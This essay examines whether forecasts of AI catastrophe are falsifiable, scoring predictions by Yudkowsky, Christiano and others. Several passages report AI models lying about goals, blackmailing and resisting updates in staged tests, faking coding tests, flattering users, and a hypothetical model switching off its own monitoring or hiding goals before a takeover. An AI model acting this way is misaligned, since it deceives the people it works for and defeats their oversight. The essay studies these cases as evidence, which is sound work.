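A defender replied that Leonardo da Vinci guessed people would one day fly, because birds do, though he was wrong about how. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is possible and are unlikely to be the best that can exist, which is a good reason to think that machines much more intelligent than people are possible. But Leonardo couldn't have learned from birds how often aeroplanes would crash. The critic accepted that superhuman AI is possible and could be dangerous, but saw no comparable argument for an 80% chance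 of doom this century.

### Ngo's request for advance predictions

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether Yudkowsky's theory had made any predictions. Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI rests on expected utility theory, which says that a consistent decision-maker acts as if it multiplied the value of each possible outcome by its probability, added up the results for each action, and chose the action with the highest total. He expects that an AI trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will tend to work roughly like this, and he thinks such a system would be very hard to control.

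Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory. He would find it strange if a theory supported such strong claims about things nobody can check yet but yielded no new predictions about things people can check now.

Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts people will want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. He compared Ngo to someone who gives evolutionary psychologists no credit for predicting that people enjoy sex, since everyone already knew that. Such a person forgets that creatures might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

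Old observations can count as evidence, but these are very weak evidence, because someone who thinks people act on habits and rules of thumb also expects them to want some things more than others. Ngo was also right that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know.

One reader of the conversation offered the sort of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back, but doing both at once wastes energy. If cells use their resources as efficiently as the theory implies, they should shut down one of the two reactions, depending on which substance is plentiful. The reader expected that if biologists found both running, they would discover some hidden benefit to the cell, and accepted that finding none would count heavily against the theory. This prediction pays rent, but natural selection has been shaping bacteria for billions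 of years, so a success there would be weak evidence about what developers produce by training an AI for a few months.

Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory whose detailed advance predictions had all come true, and that he would also like ten billion dollars. Without one, he compared himself to someone lost in a forest and trying to work out which way is north. He agreed that such a person should walk less confidently than someone with a map. Yet he had been very confident for someone without such a theory. Earlier in the same conversation, he had put the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

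### Deep knowledge and what it rules out

Yudkowsky's reply makes more sense given his distinction between deep and shallow knowledge. Someone who has caught the 8:10 bus twenty mornings in a row has shallow knowledge of it, and will expect it tomorrow. Someone who knows that the company runs the bus only in term time, and that the holidays start tomorrow, has deeper knowledge, because they know what causes the pattern. Yudkowsky thinks people who forecast AI by extending trends often have only shallow knowledge.

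Deep knowledge of this kind is mostly useful for ruling out what cannot work, and it seldom provides dates or quantities. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears, because the conservation of energy rules out every such machine. Yudkowsky rejects many proposals for controlling AI in the same way. One proposal is to have an AI only write plans, which people then read and carry out. He objects that a system able to find sufficiently powerful plans would need only one short command to carry them out itself, so most of the danger is already there.

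But ruling things out is exactly what a belief has to do to pay rent, so this doesn't excuse the theory from being tested. Physicists trust the laws of heat because people have had so many chances to break them. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on how much of its heat an engine can turn into work, which physicists now write as

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 500 kelvins and the surroundings are at 300, the limit is 40%. Every steam engine since then has been a test, and none has beaten its limit. If one appeared to, physicists would suspect a hidden source of energy, but they would also expect to find it.

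The claim that nobody can make superhuman AI safe with current methods has no such record, because nobody has built superhuman AI. Its supporters can start to build one only by ruling out things that could happen sooner. Yudkowsky gave Ngo the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines or organisms to make two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He thinks the first AI able to do this will be of a kind that ends the world. This is a clear prediction, and he would be wrong if people survived to see the strawberries, but the test may come very late.

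### Whether mathematics and science need deep thought

Yudkowsky also uses "deep" to describe a kind of thinking, as distinct from deep knowledge. A shallow thinker, in his sense, recombines patterns it has already seen, perhaps extremely fast. A deep thinker can throw away old generalisations, find new ways to represent a problem, and work out which questions to ask, even in fields where a billion training examples would cost too much to produce.

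In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would probably take deep thought. He asked why an AI capable of that would fail to notice that humans exist, or that it exists itself. On this view, AI should stay fairly safe while its thinking is shallow and become dangerous when its thinking is deep.

Ngo predicted that machines would be able to do mathematics shallowly, because it is like the board game Go. Yudkowsky felt the same way. He thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and said he would be astonished if it was harder for machines to keep up with the best human mathematicians than to develop nanotechnology. In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no AI has yet invented the kind of nanotechnology he had in mind. Both were right about the order, so the result doesn't favour either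 of them over the other.

They did disagree about research by AI that lacks much general intelligence. Ngo expected such AI to do research better than an unintelligent person, such as someone at the tenth percentile. He thought it would be odd for the AI to get that far and then stall before matching the best scientists, since all human brains are built in much the same way. Yudkowsky suspected the AI would stall below even the unintelligent person, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

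AI systems now do mathematical research far beyond the ability of nearly everyone, so the prediction appears to have failed. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems do have general intelligence, or that mathematics doesn't count as science. But if people decide which tasks are shallow only after seeing which ones AI can do safely, "shallow" will come to mean "done safely by AI". Priestley used similar reasoning to explain why some gases failed to turn calx into metal. Yudkowsky came close to acknowledging this problem when he said that the tasks AI masters surprisingly early turn out to need surprisingly little depth.

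People can test Yudkowsky's theory by sorting tasks before any AI attempts them, perhaps starting with how hard it is to get examples. A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, whereas testing a new molecular machine takes a laboratory and a lot of time. If Yudkowsky is right, AI should struggle longer with the second kind of task. Anyone who thinks laboratory work is slow would expect the same. But Yudkowsky should also expect the systems that eventually succeed at these tasks to show more signs of pursuing their own goals than equally successful mathematical systems do, which the slowness of laboratory work gives no reason to expect.

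### Scoring the guesses of 2021

Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any. He said he did not expect to know such things, except in rare flashes, and admitted that in 2014 he had not foreseen that a program would master Go within two years. When Ngo pressed him, though, he made several guesses about what people would see before the catastrophe.

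| Guess in 2021 | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone before self-driving cars are on the market | Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities | Wrong, but he had called it very tentative |
| Anime companions hold impressively humanlike conversations | xAI released one in July 2025 | Right |
| The economy stays on its old trend until the end | World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate | Right so far |
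| More likely than not, a government such as the US or UK makes no effective advance preparations | Britain set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration at its summit | Depends on "effective" |
| GPT-4 doesn't write correct science papers, and a larger model of the same design mostly doesn't either | GPT-4 didn't, but later models also learned to reason at length | Right about GPT-4, unclear after that |
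| No AI makes the two strawberries before a world-ending AI exists | No AI has made them | Untested |

This record shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Only the guess about governments came with a probability, and that was just "over 50%", so the logarithmic score is no use here. The wording was also loose. Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public near Phoenix since 2020, so Yudkowsky must have meant something bigger by self-driving cars coming to market. He softened that guess two months later, saying only that he would not be at all surprised. And he was right mostly where people who expected gradual progress would have said the same thing, as with chatty anime characters.

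Economic growth could eventually distinguish between the two views. Christiano put the chance of at least four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent even five years with AI that could dramatically increase output and was being used for it. Christiano was willing to bet, but he objected that, unless the deadline passed first, Yudkowsky could win only when the world was too close to ending for four years of such growth, and the money would then be of little use to him.

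### The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any question about technology. After much discussion they found one that would be settled soon: whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the same time limits as the students. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

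In February 2022 Christiano published the forecasts and worked out how the result should affect their reputations. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, because he had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, and would get about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Christiano added that neither had thought carefully about the question, so people could reasonably change their weights by less.

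Each man expected to come out ahead, but only slightly. If 16% was the correct probability, Yudkowsky's average gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take about 67 independent questions like this one to reach odds of 10 to 1 in his favour. To learn from such disagreements whom to trust about AI, people need many of them, or a few in which the forecasts are much further apart.

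In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had each solved five of the six problems. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky won his bit. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. That forecast was closer to his real view that machines would struggle with the most difficult problems, but Yudkowsky had not given a number for it, so nobody could score them against each other.

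The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or lower. A Google system had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the five solutions didn't demonstrate a new level of ability. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability, since they had only one attempt and wrote proofs without gaps. In 2022, Christiano had worried that a machine might win gold in a year with convenient problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months after the medal was much stronger evidence that he had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

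Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes concern the speed of progress. A medal is equally likely whether powerful AI will always obey its makers or eventually kill them, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two beliefs.

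Speed can still affect the danger indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time to fix problems. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% after a hard takeoff and 10% otherwise. If they raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, as Christiano planned to, their overall chance of catastrophe rises from 22% to 30%. But they have learned nothing from the medal about why a hard takeoff would be so dangerous, so the 50% chance of catastrophe is still an assumption.

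To test that assumption, people have to forecast how AI systems will behave. Two researchers could agree on a test in which a model can switch off its own monitoring and seems unlikely to be caught. One might give a 60% chance that the next, more capable model will do so more often than the last, and the other 20%. If it does, the first researcher gains log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.6 bits, which is more than Yudkowsky gained for the gold medal. If it doesn't, the second gains 1 bit.

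## Judging the charge that AI doom claims are unfalsifiable

Yudkowsky told people to discard beliefs that lead them to expect nothing, and critics say his forecast of an AI catastrophe is one. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made an early version of this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the position of people who fear such a catastrophe "non-scientific" and asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He said they mostly answered that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen.

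### Who made the charge, and by what standard

Andreessen was using Popper's standard of falsifiability, which the doom claim comes close to meeting. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be wrong if somebody built superintelligent AI with today's methods and people were still alive fifty years later. The experiment could kill everyone, which is a good reason not to run it, but the claim still rules out some outcomes.

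Some followers of Popper object to any confident long-range forecast about AI. The physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. On his view, a confident forecast of doom is prophecy because the future depends partly on ideas that nobody has had. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast on Popper's philosophy, object to putting probabilities on one-off events without data to estimate them from. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay by a follower of Deutsch, attributes such arguments to a confused philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood.

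But if nobody can foresee what people will discover about AI, nobody can foresee that they will discover how to keep it safe, and the title of Andreessen's essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", is also a prophecy. The Popperians are also judging Yudkowsky by a different standard from his own rent test, which relies on probabilities they distrust.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied Yudkowsky's rule to claims of AI doom. In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) described a strategy aimed at getting the development of advanced AI shut down. Barnett replied in the LessWrong discussion that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He complained that they "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". He argued that anyone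 whose model of the world justified such confidence should be able to use it to make predictions that would help other people judge whether the model was right.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) expanded this into a reply to the book. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, and they begin the essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. They would have a strong motive to reject the doom claim even if it were true, so their rejection is weak evidence against it. But readers can check their arguments, and Barnett had made the main one before the company existed.

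The essay contains four complaints that need separate replies:

- Yudkowsky and Soares predict nothing about AI systems weaker than the one that kills everyone.
- They adjust their theory to fit new results after seeing them.
- Some of their predictions have failed.
- They offer almost no evidence.

Barnett and colleagues call the theory of AI doom "functionally unfalsifiable". They also say it would most naturally lead people to expect AI systems to plot to kill everyone, which people rarely catch them doing. A theory that predicts nothing can't have failed predictions, so these complaints can't both apply to the same part of the theory.

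### Predictions about today's systems

Some people at MIRI say they did make early predictions. Sabien, who co-wrote the piece marking the book's first anniversary, says that for years they warned of AI systems that would develop drives of their own, deceive people, hack, and pursue brittle proxies, and that this is now happening. A proxy is a stand-in for the intended goal, as when a pupil aims for high marks without wanting to learn.

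In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional Anthropic scenario, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and other chatbots reinforced users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say their "alien drives" theory predicts such behavior. In that theory, training gives AI systems strange motives that lead to helpful behavior in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones.

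Proponents of the alien drives theory can reasonably treat a chatbot's everyday politeness as weak evidence, since developers train for it whatever else the training produces. But if misconduct in unusual conditions supports the theory, good behavior in those conditions would have counted against it. Suppose serious misconduct in such tests by 2025 had a 90% chance under the alien drives theory and a 50% chance under the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should have raised their confidence in alien drives to about 64% after seeing the misconduct, and should have lowered it to about 17% if there had been none.

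Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that they would have made the second change. One LessWrong reader was sure that a clean record would not have changed their minds. If so, the list illustrates their theory but isn't why they believe it. Sabien's list has a related weakness, because a prediction of "deception" without a date or a rate is easy to get right. A participant in the 2024 discussion derived two other predictions from a pessimistic view, that there would still be no clear theory of alignment and that experts would go on agreeing about things without good reasons. Many optimists also expect the first, and it would be hard to settle whether the second had come true.

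### Falsifiable compared with which rival

A popular cartoon shows a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. In an earlier LessWrong argument, a defender of the doom claim imagined people who say that the fire will kill the dog. They expect the room to get hotter and brighter, which would soon prove them right against anyone who thinks the fire will go out, but not against someone who expects the fire to grow just as fast and leave the dog unharmed.

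Daniel Kokotajlo generalised this in the 2024 discussion, after talking to Barnett in person. He wrote that calling one theory unfalsifiable is only shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. Someone who says "your theory is unfalsifiable, so I believe the opposite" is therefore misusing the idea. They should say that they find the opposite more probable for some other reason, and that they don't expect any observation to change this soon.

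Another reader objected that falsifiability isn't symmetrical. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will not come again", but nothing that happens tomorrow could refute "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo's side replied that a believer must give some chance to Jesus returning tomorrow, so every day he doesn't return is slight evidence against the belief.

That answer works only if the believer commits to dates. Suppose she is certain he will return within the next 1,000 years, with each year equally likely. After a century without him, a neighbour who had given her belief a 50% chance should lower it to about 47%. If she names no period, the neighbour can't calculate how much to lower it. The same problem arises when someone expects doom but won't say when it will happen, or what will come before it.

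The two sides were partly arguing about the word "falsifiable", as the objector noticed. He suggested calling theories that predict the same things "indistinguishable". Without the word "falsifiable", they could agree that evidence always favours one theory over another, and that some people make much riskier predictions than others. For example, an optimist might give a 90% chance that the next model will misbehave less often in an agreed test, while a pessimist gives it 50%. If the model does misbehave less often, the result favours the optimist by 1.8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the pessimist by 5 to 1. The pessimist's prediction commits to almost nothing, so the pessimist can gain from the test only because the optimist made a riskier one.

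Barnett's complaint was partly about who takes such risks. When Kokotajlo asked whether it applied to him too, Barnett said he wouldn't tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo then pointed out that his views were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. So people who expect something like MIRI's catastrophe can make testable forecasts, and the complaint is fairest against those who don't.

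### Whether GPT-4 refuted an older argument

The complaint about adjusting the theory afterwards has a history. In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. The genie, which doesn't know everything you care about, throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for fictional AI.

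Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI had described two problems, which were writing down a function that rates how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person could, and making an AI care about those ratings. He thought the first had turned out easier than MIRI expected, because GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good or bad and usually did what they meant. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever thought AI would be unable to understand them.

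Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting those things into its preferences, and people value so many things that there was a lot to get wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but wouldn't help anyone build it. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

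Barnett was right about some of the older writing. Soares drew separate arrows to the goal and to the machinery that pursues it, to show that MIRI worried about both. He also wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Language models have made that task look easier. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't expected GPT-4 and so hadn't phrased his explanations to prevent this misreading. He might have given the same answer in 2008, but nobody recorded a forecast that could show it.

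How much the result matters depends on whether people can observe the difference between understanding values and caring about them. One participant asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. If no such evidence were possible, "it doesn't really care" would be a floating belief. But people can compare what a model says with what it does. The book's supplement points out that chatbots will say that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, and then encourage those delusions over a long conversation. This is some evidence that knowing what people approve of isn't enough, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a chatbot may in some sense forget what it knows partway through.

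### Failed predictions

Critics in the 2024 discussion listed Yudkowsky's other mistakes. He had expected a small group to write a program that would then improve itself, had mocked the neural networks that now dominate AI, and had played down the importance of computing power. Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people at general science.

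These failures are a reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts less. But they mostly concern how people would build powerful AI, while the book's argument is about neural networks that developers train, so that argument could still be right. In his 2023 post, Barnett himself said that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any it got wrong ten years earlier.

A more relevant failure would be that AI models don't seem to be plotting against people. S.K., a LessWrong writer who answered the Mechanize essay point by point, says that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That explains why models haven't tried, but not why they so seldom discuss it. Yudkowsky had described a sequence of stages that explains both. At first, AI systems are too simple to consider wiping people out. Then they ramble about it, as Microsoft's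 Bing chatbot did in 2023, and companies train them to stop. Later systems have more coherent goals, which training may still change. The next systems know what people want to see, so they hide their goals, and the last ones act when they expect to win.

This sequence does predict a period of careless threats followed by good behavior, but developers who had succeeded in making AI safe would see the same pattern.

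### The Ponzi scheme and the office cookies

Barnett and colleagues say that the chapter containing the book's main argument has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and almost no research. Yudkowsky had replied to a similar complaint in the dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). In it, a spokesperson for a financier called Bernie Bankman says that everyone who withdrew after two years received 144% of their investment, a gain of 20% a year. He tells the audience to trust this observation and ignore theories about Bankman's hidden motives.

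His opponent, the Epistemologist, answers that Bankman may be investing wisely or running a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Both theories predict the payments made so far, and both are about something unseen. When the Epistemologist admits that the scheme might last another two years, the spokesperson calls the accusation unfalsifiable.

The Epistemologist then considers a coin. If one person says it is fair and another says it always lands heads, a single toss can't refute the first claim, but it has a 50% chance of refuting the second if the coin is fair. Still, someone who finds a coin in the street shouldn't assume that it always lands heads. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely with such a coin as with a fair one, but even after seeing them, the chance that the coin has two heads is only about 9%.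 Claims that are easy to refute are convenient for researchers, but they aren't more likely to be true.

This is a sound reply to anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as a synonym for "false". A later reviewer of the dialogue could not find anyone who had made the spokesperson's argument about AI in 2024. The nearest example was a 2015 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Barnett and colleagues came closer when they cited the millions of people who use AI every day without finding it plotting to kill anyone. They argued for taking this at face value by comparing it to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous or she may be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

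The cookie and Ponzi scheme analogies make the same argument with different starting probabilities. Poisoners also bake cookies and frauds also repay early investors, so neither observation helps much in deciding whom to trust. People trust the colleague because hardly any colleagues are poisoners, and they distrust Bankman because funds that gain a steady 20% every year are very often frauds. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman AI, so each analogy assumes an answer to the disputed question of how likely training is to produce dangerous goals.

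Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, whereas gradient descent, the method developers use, adjusts every connection in a network to improve its answers. They think training is more like a child's learning, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that many people raised where everyone condemns extramarital sex have it anyway. Another LessWrong reader objects that many different goals would fit the same training data, and that fine adjustments don't determine which one a model learns.

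Children and evolution are imperfect guides to neural networks, and researchers don't have to rely on either. They can train a network on known examples and see what it does in situations the examples didn't cover. Such experiments test the theories of training that both sides use to predict how a superhuman system would behave, though they can't settle how it actually would.

### What the conduct of current models favours

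Barnett and colleagues accept that models did the things on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, but say this behavior reflects human drives rather than alien ones, since people also flatter, cheat and blackmail, and Hitler was human. They also think developers can correct such faults by releasing a model, noticing problems and fixing them in the next version, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Nobody wrote down exact forecasts for these cases, so the table is a reconstruction of what each theory should have led people to expect.

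| What people observed | Alien drives | Human-like drives | Easily corrected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after a 2025 update | Likely, since approval is a proxy for help | Likely, since people flatter | Possible, but should fade once noticed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked coding tests, apologised, and did it again | Likely | Likely, since people cheat | Possible, but later models should do it less |
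| Early Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in staged tests; the final version did so rarely, but more than older models | Likely, though the improvement is a mild surprise | Likely under pressure | The improvement fits, but the rise over older models doesn't |
| Deployed models help most people most of the time | Allowed, but not a distinctive prediction | Likely | Very likely |

The flattery and the cheating barely help in choosing between alien and human-like drives. Both labels are also loose, since "human" can cover anything a person has ever done and "alien" can cover anything that seems odd. S.K. points out that almost no ordinary person would start playing a robotic Hitler because an employer had told them not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but that instruction reportedly led Grok to do so.

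People could make the labels "alien" and "behaves like a person" testable by asking beforehand how human contractors would behave in the same test. Suppose two in a hundred contractors would fake the results of a coding task. If a model fakes them in forty runs out of a hundred, "it behaves like a person" is a poor prediction, but if its rate is similar to the contractors', calling it "alien" doesn't help predict its behavior.

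Knowing whether AI systems are like aliens would matter less than either side suggests. S.K. notes that if AI systems have human drives, keeping them safe may be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis. Human-like drives that are harmless in a chatbot could also be dangerous in a system with far more power than any person has. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats the safety of such drives as a separate question from whether AI systems are like aliens.

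How easily developers can correct faults matters more, and here the evidence is mixed. Deployed models are helpful in ordinary use, which is a real success, and Barnett and colleagues are right that GPT-5 follows instructions far better than its predecessors. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no company had managed to prevent jailbreaking, in which users find text that gets a model to ignore its rules. A fall in misconduct during tests could also mean that models had become better at recognising tests, and S.K. thinks the leading ones probably recognise when they are being tested. To check, researchers could look only at runs where a model gave no sign of detecting a possible test. A fall in misconduct in those runs would be stronger evidence of improvement, although a model might detect a test without mentioning it.

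### How much good behaviour can show

If S.K. is right that no known model could take over the world, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about models' goals, since a model that can't cause great harm won't cause it, whatever its goals are. The absence of visible plotting is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and investigators find none. The chance falls to about 2% if their methods would have found such goals 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if they would have found them 30% of the time.

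The search may have been patchy. According to the book's supplement, Anthropic was the only AI company setting up the kind of staged test that reveals such conduct, and the others barely checked. Barnett and colleagues can count the lack of detected plots in their favour, but if few people were looking properly, it is much weaker evidence than their cookie analogy implies. The weakness of the search is also no evidence that hidden goals exist. Finding nothing in a weak search should leave a person close to the probability they started with, whether that was 2% or 80%.

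### What the optimists' theory forbids

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett suggests that good conduct generalises naturally from familiar situations to new ones, as people might expect of a human. He allows that GPT-4 might be faking its good nature and that smarter systems might be harder to align, but thinks his simpler explanation is more plausible. In their essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power. They compare AI at these levels to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world, and they expect developers to notice and fix problems along the way.

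This theory rules some things out. If good conduct generalises, a model that behaves well in familiar tests shouldn't behave much worse in unfamiliar ones, or when it thinks nobody is watching. If problems show up while they are still small, no AI should cause a kind of disaster that weaker systems showed no sign of. In 2023 Barnett also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. But that bet was about whether AI would understand the difference, and Yudkowsky had never denied that a sufficiently advanced AI would.

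Barnett's view of the danger itself is nearly as hard to test early as MIRI's. He said in the 2024 discussion that he expects the main risks to come long after people have gradually handed control to AI and stopped doing most of the work. Someone with that view expects the next ten years to be fairly safe whether the eventual chance of disaster is 5% or 50%, so a safe decade won't show which figure is right.

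Optimists can also explain failures afterwards. When a model flatters or cheats, they can say developers have found a problem and will fix it, and when the model stops, they can say the method works. To make "we can correct it" a prediction, they need to say how often the same fault may come back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was faking coding tests in February 2025, and in 2026 Google was still finding that its models took shortcuts in training. An optimist who thinks this is ordinary progress should be able to name a year by which the cheating will stop, or a rate of cheating that would be too high for a model trusted to work alone.

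## Checking whether people who expect AI catastrophe act on it

A person can make a testable claim about AI without believing it. Critics often point out that people who predict AI catastrophe still pay into pensions and plan holidays. They conclude that these people have only belief in belief, like the man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. Even if the critics are right, this is not evidence about AI, which could kill everyone whether or not anyone sincerely expected it. To judge whether these people are sincere, the critics also need to work out what a sincere believer would do differently.

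### How much less a believer should save

Imagine a woman who earns all her money while she is young and lives on her savings when she is old. She thinks there is a probability p that AI will kill everyone in between. Suppose her savings earn no interest, she cares about her later years as much as her present ones, and each doubling of her spending gives her the same extra satisfaction. If she saves a share s of her income, her expected satisfaction is

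ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(s)

Here ln(1 − s) is her satisfaction now, and ln(s) is her satisfaction in old age, which counts only if she lives that long. At the best value of s, she gains nothing by moving a dollar from one period to the other, so 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s. That gives s = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Chance of catastrophe before she is old | Share of income she should save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
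| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

A 20% risk of catastrophe should reduce the woman's saving by only about a ninth, even though hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Her friends would never notice the reduction, because rent and children affect saving much more. Even at a 90% risk she should save something, since she would be miserable if she survived with nothing.

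Many people who work on AI risk have given estimates nearer the top of this table than the bottom. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 of them, and 44 replied. He asked two questions about how likely AI problems were to make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and the median answers were 20% and 30%. Those futures include some in which nobody dies and some far beyond the respondents' lifetimes, so most respondents had little reason to stop saving.

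Some expectations about AI are a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that have a reason to build up wealth now because they expect AI to replace their labour and the richest households to control most of the AI. Someone who fears extinction but thinks this outcome is the most likely alternative might save as much as their neighbours do.

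### Pensions, careers and hunger strikes

Some prominent believers behave as the bottom of the table suggests. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an *Atlantic* article by Wong (2025), Nate Soares says he puts nothing into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Wong that by the time he could draw on retirement savings, he expects everything to be fully automated, if people still exist.

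Soares will have less money in old age if he is wrong, so his choice is fairly good evidence that he means what he says. Hendrycks's reason is less specific to catastrophe, since someone who expected automation to make everybody rich might also neglect their pension. Both men were talking to a journalist and run organisations that warn about AI, so they had a reason to try to impress people. Two people also can't show what most believers do. It would be better to survey people on how likely they think a catastrophe is before they retire, then compare the savings of more and less worried people of the same age and income.

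Other people have changed their work. Guido Reichstadter owned a jewellery business in Florida. He put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 and moved to San Francisco to warn people about advanced AI, according to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives.

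Reichstadter was also one of three men who went on hunger strike in September 2025. *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (SF Standard, 2025) describes him sitting outside Anthropic's office, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike at the company's headquarters. He wants Anthropic to stop developing AI, and in particular to stop using AI to improve AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

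Few people would go ten days without food for a belief they didn't hold, but a hunger strike doesn't show why the striker holds that belief. Admiring friends can make a sacrifice easier, and people have starved themselves for many causes that can't all have been right.

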